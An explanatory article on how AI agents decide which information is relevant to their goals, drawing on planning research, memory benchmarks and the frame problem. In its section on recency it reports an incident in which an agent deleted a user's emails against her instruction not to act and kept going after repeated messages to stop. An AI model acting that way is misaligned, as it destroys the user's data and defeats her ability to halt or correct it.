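# How an AI agent decides which information is relevant to its goals

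## What it means for information to be relevant to a goal

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by acting, observing the result and using it to choose its next action. Most of today's agents are built around a language model, a program that takes in text and continues it one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The model only produces text, so a second program carries out the actions it writes down, such as running a command, opening a file or searching the web, and returns the results as more text. On a long task, that text soon outgrows what the model can use, so the agent has to decide at every step which parts matter. Researchers in planning and decision theory worked on versions of this problem for decades before language models existed.

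### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The surrounding program assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of the available tools. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final answer to the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the program runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer.

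An observation is what a tool or the environment returns after an action, and a trajectory is the full sequence of actions and observations on one task. The working context is the text the model receives when it chooses its next action. In the simplest loop, the working context holds the instructions and the whole trajectory so far. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls on a single request, so the trajectory can outgrow the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens for one call. Once the accumulated text passes a set threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a process engineers call compaction.

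A larger window would be of limited help because of an effect that Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* calls context rot. The more tokens a model has in its context, the less accurately it recalls any of them. Part of the reason is that the architecture relates every token to every other, so n tokens make n² pairs. The decline is gradual and smaller in some models than in others, but an irrelevant page still makes recall of the rest less accurate, even when there is room for it.

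### Goals, subgoals and relevance

The goal is the objective that someone gave the agent for the whole task. A subgoal is an intermediate objective that the agent pursues because it helps reach the goal. In a goal tree, each subgoal sits under the goal or subgoal it serves. Information is relevant to the degree that having it can change the agent's choices in a way that affects the goal. A fact is irrelevant if no available action depends on it, or if it only makes the agent switch from one route to another equally good one.

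*No Abstraction Without a Goal*, a short forum post, argues that every summary leaves out information, and that the choice of what to leave out only makes sense relative to some goal. Its example is a scout who tells a general how many bombers are in the enemy's hangar but doesn't mention the bluejays he saw. When a commenter suggested that the scout might have wanted to list the wildlife, the author replied that providing such a list is not a subgoal of winning the war. Counting bombers, by contrast, fits somewhere in the general's goal tree.

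A commenter then described a case in which the wildlife list would be relevant. If an enemy attack delays the supply train, the army has to feed itself, and hunting is one way to do that. The general could use the list to judge whether there is anything to hunt and whether the enemy could live off the land too. Seemingly anything can be relevant to any goal under some circumstance. The author conceded having spoken too strongly and treated relevance as a matter of degree instead. In a weighted graph of subgoals, the wildlife list would probably carry less weight than the bomber count.

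The commenter was not satisfied with that, with some reason. A single fixed weight hides the conditions under which a fact starts to matter, which were the point of the objection. Information about the bluejays deserves almost no weight while the trains run and rather more when they stop. No agent can work through every circumstance in which every fact might matter, a difficulty related to the frame problem (how a program can tell which facts an action leaves unchanged). So an agent needs to use rough weights and revise them when its situation changes.

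Another objection questioned whether the example needs a goal at all. Bombers affect who will hold the land and which buildings will survive, so knowing about them helps predict more of the distant future than knowing about bluejays does, whatever one wants. The author replied that caring about land and buildings already reflects one's values. Both views seem partly right. An agent that doesn't yet know its goal can reasonably favor facts with wide effects, while one that does know it can be more selective.

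Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemCredit*, put a number on relevance of this conditional kind. They ask whether an agent would decide worse without a particular memory, and define the memory's worth as

U(m; s, S) = E[Q | s, S ∪ {m}] − E[Q | s, S]

Here m is the memory, s is the situation in which the agent must decide, S is the set of other memories already in its working context, and Q is the quality of the decision as the environment scores it. E is the expected value, so the formula subtracts the expected quality without the memory from the expected quality with it. To estimate this difference, they used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, where they could restore the same moment twice and let the same model choose with and without the memory. Of 1,041 comparisons, 86.9% showed no measurable difference. A memory's average worth was 0.176 in situations where something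 had failed and 0.029 elsewhere. That fits the commenter's point about the supply train, that stored facts matter most when the plan has broken down.

The same test determines what an agent can discard. According to *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026), an agent must preserve distinctions that can change a required response and can discard other details. The paper defines information pressure as the amount of information a task requires divided by the amount the agent's storage can hold. An agent that must retain twelve independent values but has room for eight has an information pressure of 1.5. Above 1, no agent can guarantee success in every case, however capable it is. At 1 or below, success is possible, but the agent still has to keep the right information.

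*Trust in Relevance* (Paglieri and Castelfranchi, 2012) also defines relevance by goals, but slightly differently. Information is relevant to a goal if it could support a belief that the agent uses at any point in handling that goal. Besides finding a means to the goal, these uses include noticing that the goal is already met or has become impossible, detecting a conflict with another goal, and understanding afterwards why an attempt failed.

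They insist that relevance is not the same as usefulness, and give two arguments. First, a forecast of rain is as relevant as a forecast of sun to someone who plans to hike tomorrow, but an agent that ranked information by how far it advances the plan would attend to the forecast of sun first. Second, a code is far less useful when it is one of a thousand that open a safe than when it is the only one, but it is just as relevant to opening the safe.

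Defining relevance by whether information could change an agent's choice gives the same result for the hike, as long as relevance is judged before the forecast is known, because the forecast determines whether to go. The result for the safe is different, because an agent that already has a working code would do nothing differently after learning another. This result is more practical for an agent with limited memory, but Guo and colleagues point out that when two memories contain the same necessary fact, removing either one may have no effect. An agent that therefore dropped both would lose the fact.

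### Similarity, truth and recency

Most agent memory systems retrieve stored texts that are similar in meaning to the current request. The survey *AI Meets Brain* (2025) describes this approach as dominant and identifies its underlying hypothesis, that relevance is equivalent to semantic similarity. Typically, a model converts each stored text and the request into lists of numbers (embeddings), and the system fetches the texts whose embeddings are closest to the request's.

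*Keep It InMind* (2026), a benchmark for agent memory, includes a case in which a user with a tree-nut allergy asks for a macaron recipe. The request doesn't mention nuts, but macarons contain almond flour, so the allergy is about the most important thing the assistant could recall. One of the memory systems answered correctly when the user asked about the allergy directly, but failed to take it into account when asked for the recipe.

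In *Jetriever*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ranked 241 past exchanges, one of which held the needed fact, for each of the benchmark's 125 requests of this type. BM25, a standard word-matching method, put that exchange first in at most 1.6% of cases, and a small embedding model never did. For a question about cold medicine, the user's earlier mention of hypertension ranked 54th by embedding and 178th by word-matching. A model that judged each exchange on whether a good answer needed it put the right one first in 84.8% of cases. The same group built the benchmark from requests whose link to the stored fact depends on world knowledge rather than shared words, so the figures show how badly similarity can fail but give little evidence of how often it does. Li and colleagues acknowledge that similarity is hard to beat when the request and the memory name the same things.

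The household tasks of Guo and colleagues are a less hand-picked sample. The rank correlation between a memory's similarity to the current situation and its measured worth was close to zero (−0.011) overall, though it ranged from −0.191 to +0.135 across parts of the data. Many memories were tied at zero worth, which limited how strongly any score could correlate with it. Even a predictor that the researchers trained for the purpose reached only 0.220.

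One way for an agent to find relevant information that doesn't resemble its goal is to store the connection between them. *WISE* (2026) describes a Minecraft agent that recalls seeing a cow when its task involves beef, because a graph in its memory links the two.

Information can be true without being relevant. Paglieri and Castelfranchi imagine asking a friend for a dinner recipe and hearing that the weather in Bali is perfect for the beach. The report may be accurate and complete, but it doesn't help with dinner. Verifying an observation is therefore not enough reason for an agent to include it in its working context.

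Recency is often a decent guide to relevance. Anthropic's engineers note that timestamps can serve as a proxy for it, and Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, resumes after compaction with a summary plus the five files it accessed most recently. But recency fails as a guide for instructions given early in a task. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who according to Fortune (2026) works on safety and alignment in Meta's superintelligence team, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". According to her account, reproduced in Willison (2026), this had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which removed the instruction, and the agent began deleting her mail. The instruction was older than the emails that displaced it but mattered more than any of them. Yue blames the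 deletions on the lost instruction, but that can't fully explain them, since her screenshot also shows the agent continuing after several new messages telling it to stop.

A memory can be true and up to date and still leave out what matters. *Correct Now, Insufficient Later* (2026) tests memories on pairs of histories that have the same current answer but different older evidence. An agent that stores only the current value of a setting can answer any question about the present, but it can't restore the previous value if someone later asks it to undo the last change.

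### Why relevance often shows only afterwards

Paglieri and Castelfranchi observe that agents often realise only afterwards whether a piece of information was relevant. In their example, a traveller choosing between the train and the plane to Rome hears that John will not use his car all week. He dismisses this, failing to see that he could borrow the car and drive. The information was relevant all along, but he did not recognise this because his plan included only the train and the plane, with no subgoal of driving to Rome.

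Paglieri and Castelfranchi don't blame him for leaving cars out of his search. That was sensible before he heard the remark if he owned no car, his friends could rarely spare theirs, and hiring one cost too much. Any agent that judges information against its current goal tree has the same problem, because it will tend to dismiss the very facts that would have shown the tree to be incomplete. Paglieri and Castelfranchi describe a partial safeguard that people use. When a source they trust to be relevant makes a puzzling remark, they assume it has a point and look for it.

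An agent with a good goal tree can also discard a fact it will later need, because the question that makes the fact matter may not have come up yet. *MIGRO* (2026) proves that if two different histories leave the same stored summary, and a later question has a different answer for each, then no method that uses only the question and the summary can guarantee the right answer for both. For example, if an agent overwrites an original budget of 17 with the new figure of 19, even a much stronger model cannot recover the 17 from what remains.

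How often this causes problems depends on how the agent chooses what to store. *MemSIF* (2026) compared how important an utterance seemed when it was stored with how useful it proved when a question arrived. Judgements made at storage time underestimated later usefulness in 43.71% of the queries with at least one critical piece of evidence. When a system also compacted its memory based on those judgements, nearly half of the evidence needed for the questions became unrecoverable.

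### What to find out, what to keep in view, what to bring back

An agent on a long task has to judge relevance at three moments, and it knows different things at each. When it decides what to find out, it knows its goal but doesn't yet have the information, so it may ask the wrong question. Paglieri and Castelfranchi describe a tourist who wants to leave by train today and asks a clerk where to find a schedule. The clerk replies that the staff are on strike and no trains are running. A search tool that answered the literal query would have returned the schedule. Decision theorists judge whether a question is worth asking by the value of information, which is the expected improvement in the outcome from learning the answer before choosing.

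An agent decides what information to keep in view before it knows what questions will come up later. Anthropic warns that aggressive compaction can lose details "whose importance only becomes apparent later". It advises engineers to first tune the compaction instructions to capture everything relevant, and only then to trim.

By the time an agent decides what to bring back, it has its question, but the information is outside its working context. Anthropic describes some agents that keep file paths, saved queries and web links and load the contents when they need them, and others that write notes to read later. In one such note, a Claude model playing Pokémon recorded that its Pikachu had gained eight levels toward a target of ten over 1,234 steps of training on Route 1. Because the note includes the target as well as the progress so far, the model can reread it and tell what the training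 was for and whether two more levels are still worth gaining.

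## Tracing backward from the goal when the available actions are known

An agent that knows what each of its actions requires and changes can work out which facts are relevant to its goal before it acts. It starts with the goal, identifies the actions that would achieve it and what those actions require, then repeats this for each requirement until it finds no new ones. This method, backward tracing, needs a complete list of the available actions, which many agents lack. Where the list exists, researchers can prove which facts are safe to ignore.

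### Means-ends analysis and STRIPS

Allen, de Mello Koch and colleagues write in *Simplifying Planning Tasks with Fact-Level Relevance Analysis* that the earliest planners, including the General Problem Solver that Newell, Shaw and Simon described in 1959, let the goal guide their search. The General Problem Solver used means-ends analysis. It compared the current situation with the goal, found a difference, and looked for an action that would reduce it. If that action wasn't possible yet, making it possible became a subgoal, which the program handled the same way. For instance, someone who wants to get a report to a client thinks of sending it, finds that it isn't written, and makes writing it a subgoal.

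A program can only do this if it has a description of its actions. The usual format comes from STRIPS, a planner that the Stanford Research Institute developed in 1971 and used on a robot called Shakey. As Aiello and Georgievski explain in *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024), each action has preconditions (facts that must hold before it), an add list (facts it makes true) and a delete list (facts it makes false). A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Carrying out action a in state s gives the new state

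s′ = (s ∪ add(a)) \ del(a)

Take an office assistant with six actions, none of which deletes anything.

| Action | Needs | Gives |
|---|---|---|
| Send | report-finished, address-known | delivered |
| Write | data-loaded, template-open | report-finished |
| Load | password-known | data-loaded |
| Lookup | directory-open | address-known |
| Repaint | theme-chosen | dashboard-blue |
| Book | calendar-open | room-booked |

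The goal is "delivered". With only eleven facts, a person can see that the color of the dashboard doesn't matter. Practical problems are rarely this small. Aiello and Georgievski describe a freight company with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations, where the single action of loading a container onto a truck has 45 million possible versions.

### Working back one action at a time

Backward search, also called regression, replaces the goal step by step with conditions from which the agent could reach it. At each step the program looks for an action that is relevant to the current subgoal t, meaning that it adds at least one of the facts in t. The action must also be consistent with t, meaning that it deletes none of them. Suda (2013), in *Duality in STRIPS planning*, gives the next subgoal as

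t′ = (t \ add(a)) ∪ pre(a)

The program removes from the subgoal whatever the action adds, then puts in the action's preconditions. It stops when the initial state contains everything in the subgoal.

For the goal {delivered}, the only relevant action is Send, and regressing over it replaces the goal with Send's preconditions, {report-finished, address-known}. Regressing over Write then replaces report-finished with data-loaded and template-open. Lookup replaces address-known with directory-open, and Load replaces data-loaded with password-known. If the template and the directory are open and the agent knows the password, the search ends. The plan is these actions in reverse order: Load, Lookup, Write, Send.

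The consistency test matters when actions have side effects. If looking up an address closed the template, the program couldn't regress over Lookup while template-open was part of the subgoal. It would have to schedule Lookup after Write, when the assistant no longer needs the template.

Suda notes that the relevance test affects only efficiency. Regressing over Repaint would add theme-chosen to the subgoal and remove nothing, so any solution to the new subgoal would also solve the old one. The program therefore loses no solutions by skipping Repaint.

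Most planners search forward from the initial state, even though backward search considers only relevant actions. Aiello and Georgievski explain that backward search works with sets of possible states, for which it is hard to design a good estimate of the remaining distance. Suda proved that searching forward through a suitably mirrored version of a task is equivalent to searching backward through the original, and tested planners on both versions. With three minutes per problem, the forward planner FF solved 1,009 of 1,564 competition problems but only 136 of the mirrored ones. Another forward planner, LAMA, solved 1,192 and 175. Part of that gap may exist because the planners' designers had fitted them closely to ordinary problems.

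Forward planners have the opposite weakness of wasting effort on irrelevant possibilities. In *Ignoring Irrelevant Facts and Operators in Plan Generation*, Nebel, Dimopoulos and Koehler (1997) added paint colors to a block-stacking task in which every block began white and had to end white. Adding more colors slowed Graphplan, a forward planner, but made no visible difference to UCPOP, a backward planner. Graphplan was so much faster to begin with that it usually still finished first. Researchers therefore looked for a way to use backward tracing to remove irrelevant information before a forward search begins.

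### Collecting every relevant fact

A regression search follows one route at a time, whereas a filter needs every fact that could matter on any route. Allen and colleagues give an algorithm for this, adapted from earlier work by Ronen Brafman. It keeps a set of facts F, which starts as the goal G, and a set of actions A, which starts empty. Each round i does two things:

Aᵢ = Aᵢ₋₁ ∪ {a : eff(a) ∩ Fᵢ₋₁ ≠ ∅}

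Fᵢ = Fᵢ₋₁ ∪ the preconditions of every action in Aᵢ

The first line adds every action with an effect, eff(a), that is already in the set of relevant facts. The second line adds whatever those actions need. The algorithm stops when a round changes nothing.

For the office assistant, F starts as {delivered}. In round one, the algorithm selects Send and adds its preconditions, report-finished and address-known, to F. In round two, it selects Write and Lookup and adds data-loaded, template-open and directory-open. In round three, it selects Load and adds password-known. No action produces the password, so round four changes nothing and the algorithm stops with 7 of the 11 facts in F. The other four are theme-chosen, dashboard-blue, calendar-open and room-booked.

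The calendar becomes relevant if the assistant gains one more action, Ask, which gets the password from a colleague in a meeting and needs room-booked. Ask produces a relevant fact, so it enters in round four with room-booked, and Book follows in round five with calendar-open, bringing the total to nine relevant facts. The calendar is now relevant because a chain of actions connects it to the goal. Its description is no more similar to "delivered" than before, so text similarity would give no reason to select it.

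Allen and colleagues prove that this filter keeps every action in any plan without wasted steps. Suppose the algorithm had left out some of the actions in such a plan, and consider the last of those omitted actions. F contains the goal, and because the algorithm kept every later action, F also contains the preconditions of those actions. The omitted action must produce one of these facts, or it would be a wasted step. But the algorithm adds every action that produces a fact in F, so it can't have left this one out.

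To be safe, the filter keeps many facts that turn out not to matter. In the block-stacking task of Nebel and colleagues, the goal mentions white, so every action that paints a block white counts as relevant, along with whatever that action needs. Spare blocks on the table cause a similar problem. Nebel and colleagues report that plain backward tracing saved nothing in almost all the cases they considered. They also prove that deciding whether a plan could do without a given fact is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as planning itself. An agent therefore can't generally expect to learn exactly what is relevant with much less work than it takes to solve the task.

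### Pruning more, and what that can lose

An agent can prune more by taking account of what is already true. If the office assistant knows the password at the start, the nine-fact answer includes a room and a calendar that the assistant doesn't need. Allen and colleagues therefore look for causal links, which are facts that hold at the start and that no relevant action can undo. The agent needs no action to produce such a fact, so the algorithm doesn't trace back beyond it, and the count returns to 7. The password is still among the seven because the assistant needs it. The check errs toward keeping facts. If loading the data used up a one-time password, the algorithm would bring back the room and the calendar, although a plan that loads the data once never needs them.

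Another way is to merge actions that achieve the same result. In a Minecraft task from Allen and colleagues, a tribe can get food by gathering, which requires someone to be hungry, or by hunting, which has no requirements and the same cost. After merging the two, the algorithm no longer treats hunger as relevant and drops the action of waiting to become hungry. It also loses the valid plan of waiting and then gathering. Allen and colleagues prove that the algorithm always keeps the shortest of the lowest-cost plans. That is enough if the task description is right, but an agent that found hunting impossible after all would have already discarded the plan to wait and gather.

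The benefit of the extra pruning depends on the task. Earlier planners traced variables instead of facts, so they kept every action that changes the dashboard's color even when the goal calls only for blue. Across 65 domains from the International Planning Competition, tracing facts removed only about 3% more actions and raised the number of solved tasks from 981 to 990. Merging added almost nothing in those domains and took far longer to run. On 80 Minecraft tasks, tracing facts alone solved 20, no more than the standard method, but the version with causal links and merging solved 70. In the largest tasks it solved, that version cut 32,349 actions to 120. Allen and colleagues designed the Minecraft tasks to showcase their method, so the size of that gain is weak evidence of how much the method would help elsewhere. But a general-purpose agent's work is probably more like the Minecraft tasks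 than the competition's, since the agent carries knowledge for many tasks and needs only a small part of it for each.

This work grew out of task scoping, a method for agents with such broad knowledge that Kumar, Fishman and colleagues developed in *Task Scoping* (2020). They distinguish facts that could never matter to a goal from facts that don't matter given the initial state. In their example, an agent in a playroom wants to frighten a toy monkey by throwing a ball at a bell, which works only while music is playing. The room's temperature never matters. The lights don't matter if the music is already on, but otherwise the agent needs light to press the button that starts it.

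Task scoping starts from the goal facts that aren't already guaranteed. It then groups actions that have the same effect on the relevant facts, and records which other facts each group might change. If an action requires a fact that is not yet true, or that one of these side effects could change, that fact becomes relevant and the process repeats. Kumar and colleagues prove that the reduced problem still contains an optimal plan. In one Minecraft task with about 10¹³⁵ states, a planner took over 57 minutes to find the best plan, and just over three and a half minutes after the irrelevant parts were removed. They report a speedup of more than thirty times in their Minecraft experiments, including the time for scoping.

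RIFO, a filter that Nebel and colleagues proposed in 1997, prunes without any such guarantee. It traces backward from the goal, ignoring the facts that actions delete, and looks for the smallest set of initial facts from which the goal seems reachable. Suppose the goals are x and y. One action makes x from a and b, another makes x from b and c, and a third makes y from c. The sets {a, b, c} and {b, c} would both suffice, so RIFO keeps b and c and discards a.

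However, a resource can look sufficient only because the program ignores the effects of using it up. In a set of rocket cargo problems, RIFO discarded one of the rockets and left the task unsolvable. In route-finding problems, it often kept only one direction of a road that the plan had to use in both directions. The most selective setting worked in 55% of the examples that Nebel and colleagues took from Graphplan's collection. A less selective setting, which kept every set tied for smallest, worked in 86%.

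RIFO was still useful when it worked. On a city-grid problem, Graphplan ran out of memory after 24 hours. RIFO took 14 seconds to reduce the problem, and Graphplan then solved it in another 12. If RIFO removed too much, Graphplan usually detected this quickly, and the user could try a milder setting or return to the full problem. An agent that deletes old observations to save space can't recover from a bad filter this way, because it no longer has the full problem. By 2001 RIFO had lost much of its practical appeal. Hoffmann and Nebel's *RIFO Revisited* noted that RIFO often took longer to run than a planner of that time needed to solve the entire task.

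### Scoring facts by how often plans need them

The methods so far sort facts into relevant and irrelevant. *Relevance Score* (Kim and Sridharan, 2024) instead gives each fact a number between 0 and 1. The score builds on landmarks, which are facts that must be true at some point in every plan. Landmarks make good subgoals, but a problem with several separate routes to the goal may have none apart from the goal and the initial facts.

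Their score is the probability that a randomly choosing agent would need the fact. This imaginary agent traces backward from the goal, ignoring deletions. When it needs a fact, it picks one of the actions that could produce it, each with equal probability. When it picks an action, it needs all the action's preconditions. If Ξ(l, n) is the probability of needing fact l somewhere below point n in this tree, then

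- at a fact, Ξ(l, n) is the average of Ξ(l, c) over the actions c that could produce it;
- at an action, Ξ(l, n) = 1 − ∏(1 − Ξ(l, c)), where c runs over its preconditions.

The second rule gives the probability that at least one of the preconditions leads to l. Suppose the office assistant can get the password either by asking the colleague or by an automatic reset that needs its inbox open. Report-finished scores 1 because every route needs it. Room-booked, calendar-open and inbox-open each score 0.5. Once the assistant has the password, the tree below that fact disappears and those three scores drop to 0. The score changes with the situation, as the critic of the scout's wildlife list wanted a weight to do.

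To guide a planner, Kim and Sridharan add up the scores of all the facts in a state's tree and use the total to estimate how much remains to be done. They compared this with counting the landmarks still to be reached, using the same planner for both. On standard problems, their method solved 273 and landmark counting solved 370. (These counts come from a table whose entries add up to 529 problems, although the paper gives the total as 674.) On problems that both methods solved, theirs took roughly 950 times as long on average, with enormous variation.

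They then built 500 problems without useful landmarks by joining pairs of unrelated problems, so that solving either one was enough. Their method solved 335 of these and landmark counting solved 122, because landmark counting had no guidance until the search happened to reach a goal fact. But where both methods succeeded, the relevance score led to plans about twice as long. These plans often included steps from both halves of the joined problem, because the score rewards progress on any route to the goal, even when one route is enough.

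Kim and Sridharan recommend their score only for problems with few or no useful landmarks. If an agent with a limited working context ranked facts this way before choosing a plan, it could fill that context with only part of what it needs for each of several plans. It would do better to choose a plan first and then score the facts again.

### Backward chaining in natural language

All of these methods need someone to write the actions in a formal language. *LAMBADA* (Kazemi, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applied backward tracing to logic puzzles written in ordinary sentences, using a language model to carry out each step. Under one rule, rough, cold people are blue, so to show that Eric is blue, the program has to show that he is rough and that he is cold. A rule works like an action, with its conditions as preconditions and its conclusion as the effect. Nothing becomes false, so the program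 doesn't have to handle deletions.

LAMBADA calls the model for four separate jobs. It first checks whether a stated fact settles the goal. If no fact does, it selects the rules whose conclusions match the goal, turns the conditions of one rule into subgoals, and tries to prove each subgoal in the same way. Once it has proved the conditions, it checks whether the rule's conclusion confirms or contradicts the goal. If the program runs out of rules or reaches a depth limit, it answers "unknown".

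Kazemi and colleagues used PaLM 540B, a Google model from 2022, to compare LAMBADA with two other approaches. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning in one go. Selection-Inference works forward by repeatedly picking some facts and rules, drawing a conclusion and adding it to the known facts. On ProofWriter puzzles of up to five steps, including ones whose answer was "unknown", LAMBADA's accuracy was, in relative terms, 44% higher than chain-of-thought's and 56% higher than Selection-Inference's. On five-step puzzles from PrOntoQA, the gains were 37% and 113%.

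LAMBADA and chain-of-thought differed more in their proofs than in their answers. The researchers read 50 of the five-step ProofWriter cases that chain-of-thought had answered correctly, and found a correct proof in only 28% of them. Often the model had invented a fact or rule that led straight to the conclusion. LAMBADA produced mostly correct proofs and needed 11.8 times fewer model calls than Selection-Inference on the deepest puzzles, though still many more than chain-of-thought. Working forward became harder with each step because every new conclusion gave the model more facts to choose from.

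When Kazemi and colleagues simply told the model to write out its chain of thought from the goal to the facts, its proofs were substantially worse than when it worked from the facts to the goal. The gains from backward reasoning seem to have come from a program that kept track of the subgoals and gave the model one small question at a time.

Rule selection, the job of choosing relevant material, was the least accurate of the four. When the researchers switched to a smaller model with 62 billion parameters, fact checking and rule selection became much less accurate, while splitting a rule into subgoals stayed almost as accurate. Their explanation is that selection requires comparing a goal with many candidates at once.

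PaLM is several generations old, so these margins probably don't hold for current models. Kazemi and colleagues expected that stronger models wouldn't need questions divided so finely. LAMBADA's prompt also contained every rule, so the system didn't have to discover which rules exist. Later systems don't need to be given every rule and have the language model write the goal tree itself.

### The frame problem

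A planner has to know what its actions leave unchanged as well as what they change. If the office assistant repaints the dashboard, a person would assume that the template is still open, but this doesn't follow in ordinary logic from a statement that repainting makes the dashboard blue. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named this difficulty the frame problem in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules, one for painting an object and one for moving it. If someone paints a red object blue and then moves it to the garden, the rules imply that it is in the garden but not that it is still blue, because they leave open whether moving changes its color.

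Stating everything that each action leaves unchanged would take almost M × N statements for M actions and N properties. The six original office actions and eleven facts make 66 pairs, of which only six are changes, so the description would need 60 statements that nothing changes. STRIPS avoids these statements by the convention that anything on neither the add list nor the delete list stays as it was. Logicians took longer to express this default because a default has to allow for exceptions, and in classical logic a new premise can never cancel an old conclusion. The Encyclopedia describes this technical problem as now more or less solved.

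Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, describes how philosophers extended the term "frame problem" from a "technical annoyance" to supposedly fundamental objections to computational accounts of the mind. Daniel Dennett asked how a creature with many beliefs can keep them roughly faithful to the world when it acts. Jerry Fodor asked how a robot's program could determine which beliefs to reconsider.

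In the Encyclopedia's example, a robot takes a cup from a cupboard. It updates its record of the cup's position and leaves its other records unchanged, a strategy that Drew McDermott called letting sleeping dogs lie. If a spoon was in the cup, the spoon has moved too, but the robot doesn't check because its goal didn't involve a spoon. If the robot later needed the spoon to stir the tea, it would wrongly look for it in the cupboard.

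What is relevant for the robot to reconsider depends on its task. Removing the cup matters to a robot making tea because the robot can now fill the cup, and to a robot cleaning the cupboard because part of the shelf is now uncovered. Hubert Dreyfus argued that this leads to a regress, since a program would have to recognize the context from its relevant features, but would need a wider context to tell which features were relevant. Fodor argued that anything could turn out to be relevant, so the robot can't tell when to stop thinking.

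Backward tracing stops the regress only inside a model that someone has already built. The goal supplies the context, and the lists of preconditions and effects determine which facts matter to it. According to Aiello and Georgievski, classical planning assumes that the planner knows the initial state completely, that the outcome of every action is certain, and that nothing changes unless the agent changes it. The proofs about safe pruning depend on the same assumptions. If someone else could switch off the music in the playroom, the lights would matter again. Every algorithm above would classify an email saying that the client has moved to another firm as irrelevant to the office assistant, because none of the assistant's seven facts mentions where the client works.

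Choosing which facts to include in a planner's description is itself a judgement about relevance. Fodor illustrated this by inventing the "fridgeon", which he defined as any particle that exists while his fridge is on. If being a fridgeon counts as a fact about a particle, switching on the fridge changes every particle in the universe, and it is no longer true that most actions leave most things unchanged. Planners avoid this problem because the people who write their descriptions leave such properties out.

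Language models avoid part of this problem. Nobody has to tell a model that a client's change of employer affects a delivery, because it can draw on its training text. It also doesn't store its knowledge as a list of separate sentences, the design Fodor and Dennett mostly had in mind, although the Encyclopedia notes that some philosophers think the problem arises for neural networks too. But an agent built around a language model does keep such a list in its notes and past observations, and after each action it faces Fodor's question of which of them are now out of date.

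Li and colleagues' experiments on conversation memory are good evidence that a model can recognize relevance without a written rule. But their model judged every stored exchange. The Encyclopedia considers the same approach for its robot, going through the whole database after every movement, and rejects it as impractical once the database is large. A fast index doesn't solve the problem, because someone has to know what to look up. A web search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but only after someone realizes that bananas and mandolins matter.

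McDermott answered that people miss consequences too, and that a machine needn't do better. Fodor objected that this leaves open where the limit should lie. The objection matters in practice because anyone building an agent has to decide how many stored items the model will examine before it acts, and the item about the spoon may come just after that limit.

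## Splitting a goal into subgoals and deciding what each needs to know

An agent that browses websites or edits someone else's code has no list of what each possible action requires and changes. It can still work backward from its goal, but a language model has to supply the requirements from general knowledge, and it may miss some or invent others. The proofs about safe pruning don't cover a goal tree written this way, so the agent has to keep checking the tree against what happens as it works.

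### Stating a subgoal and closing it

An agent asked to "organize a good workshop" has no way to tell from that request when it has finished. A checkable version of the goal might be a confirmed room for 40 people on June 12, with step-free access and lunch, for at most $3,000 in total. The agent then works out what must be true for that goal to be met and writes down each condition as a subgoal, along with what it is for and a test for when it is done.

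| Subgoal | Serves | Done when | Needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book a room | the workshop | the venue confirms June 12 | price, capacity, access |
| List possible rooms | booking a room | three rooms have a price, a capacity and an access report | city, date, budget |
| Order lunch | the workshop | a caterer confirms 40 meals | diets, whether the venue allows outside caterers |
| Invite people | the workshop | everyone on the list has an invitation | names, addresses, venue |

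The second column lets the agent check whether a task still has a purpose. If the organizer decides to skip lunch, the agent no longer needs to order it or find out about diets. The agent uses the last column to decide what to look for and which observations to keep.

Next the agent picks a subgoal to work on, preferably one whose requirements it already has. For example, it shouldn't order lunch before it knows the venue's rules on caterers. While it works on a subgoal, the agent judges new observations mainly by what that subgoal needs. When the subgoal passes its test, the agent records the result and goes back to the parent goal.

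The test can be hard to apply because the agent has to compare a short sentence with a complicated situation. *ProLoop* (Zou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) splits this comparison into smaller ones for a household robot. A language model turns a subgoal such as "heat the mug" into conditions, each with a property, an object and a desired value. A small trained classifier compares each condition with the program's record of the current state and labels it supported, unresolved or contradicted. If every condition is supported, the subgoal is complete. If a condition is contradicted or an action is invalid, the robot has deviated and needs to correct itself. Otherwise, it carries on.

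It matters whether a subgoal is unresolved or contradicted. If the record doesn't include the mug's temperature, the robot may not have reached the microwave yet, but if the record lists the mug as cooled, continuing with the same actions won't help.

### Subgoals too general to guide a choice

A subgoal can fit the goal but be too broad to help the agent reach it. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SELFGOAL*, give the example of an agent in an auction with the subgoal "earn more money". This only restates the goal. It doesn't narrow down the agent's actions or the facts it needs, because bidding and passing could both earn money and nearly every fact about the auction is relevant. "Watch for bargains" is better, because the agent then knows to compare an item's price with its value. The best subgoal also depends on the situation. For example, "bid on the most expensive item" is a poor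 subgoal when the budget is tight.

SelfGoal therefore builds its goal tree while the agent is acting. The tree starts with only the overall goal, and each round has three steps:

1. The model reads the current situation and the leaves of the tree (the subgoals with nothing beneath them) and selects the few that would help most with the main goal.
2. The program adds those subgoals to the prompt, and the model chooses an action.
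3. The model splits each selected subgoal into more concrete ones, taking account of what just happened. The program updates the tree with any new subgoal whose text isn't too similar to an existing leaf.

The program stops growing the tree when several rounds in a row add nothing. The prompt for choosing an action contains only five subgoals, so a large tree doesn't fill the working context.

The similarity limit controls how detailed the tree becomes. In auction and bargaining games, the strictest limit kept the tree shallow and gave the worst results, but the loosest limit didn't give the best. Yang and colleagues suggest that near-duplicates crowded the list, so the model kept selecting several versions of the same advice and missed other useful subgoals.

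In a test of the selection step alone, letting a language model select the subgoals worked better in both games than selecting them at random or by embedding similarity. In bargaining, similarity did worse than random selection, possibly because the subgoals were only a few words long. This agrees with the evidence from memory systems that similarity is a poor guide to what an agent needs.

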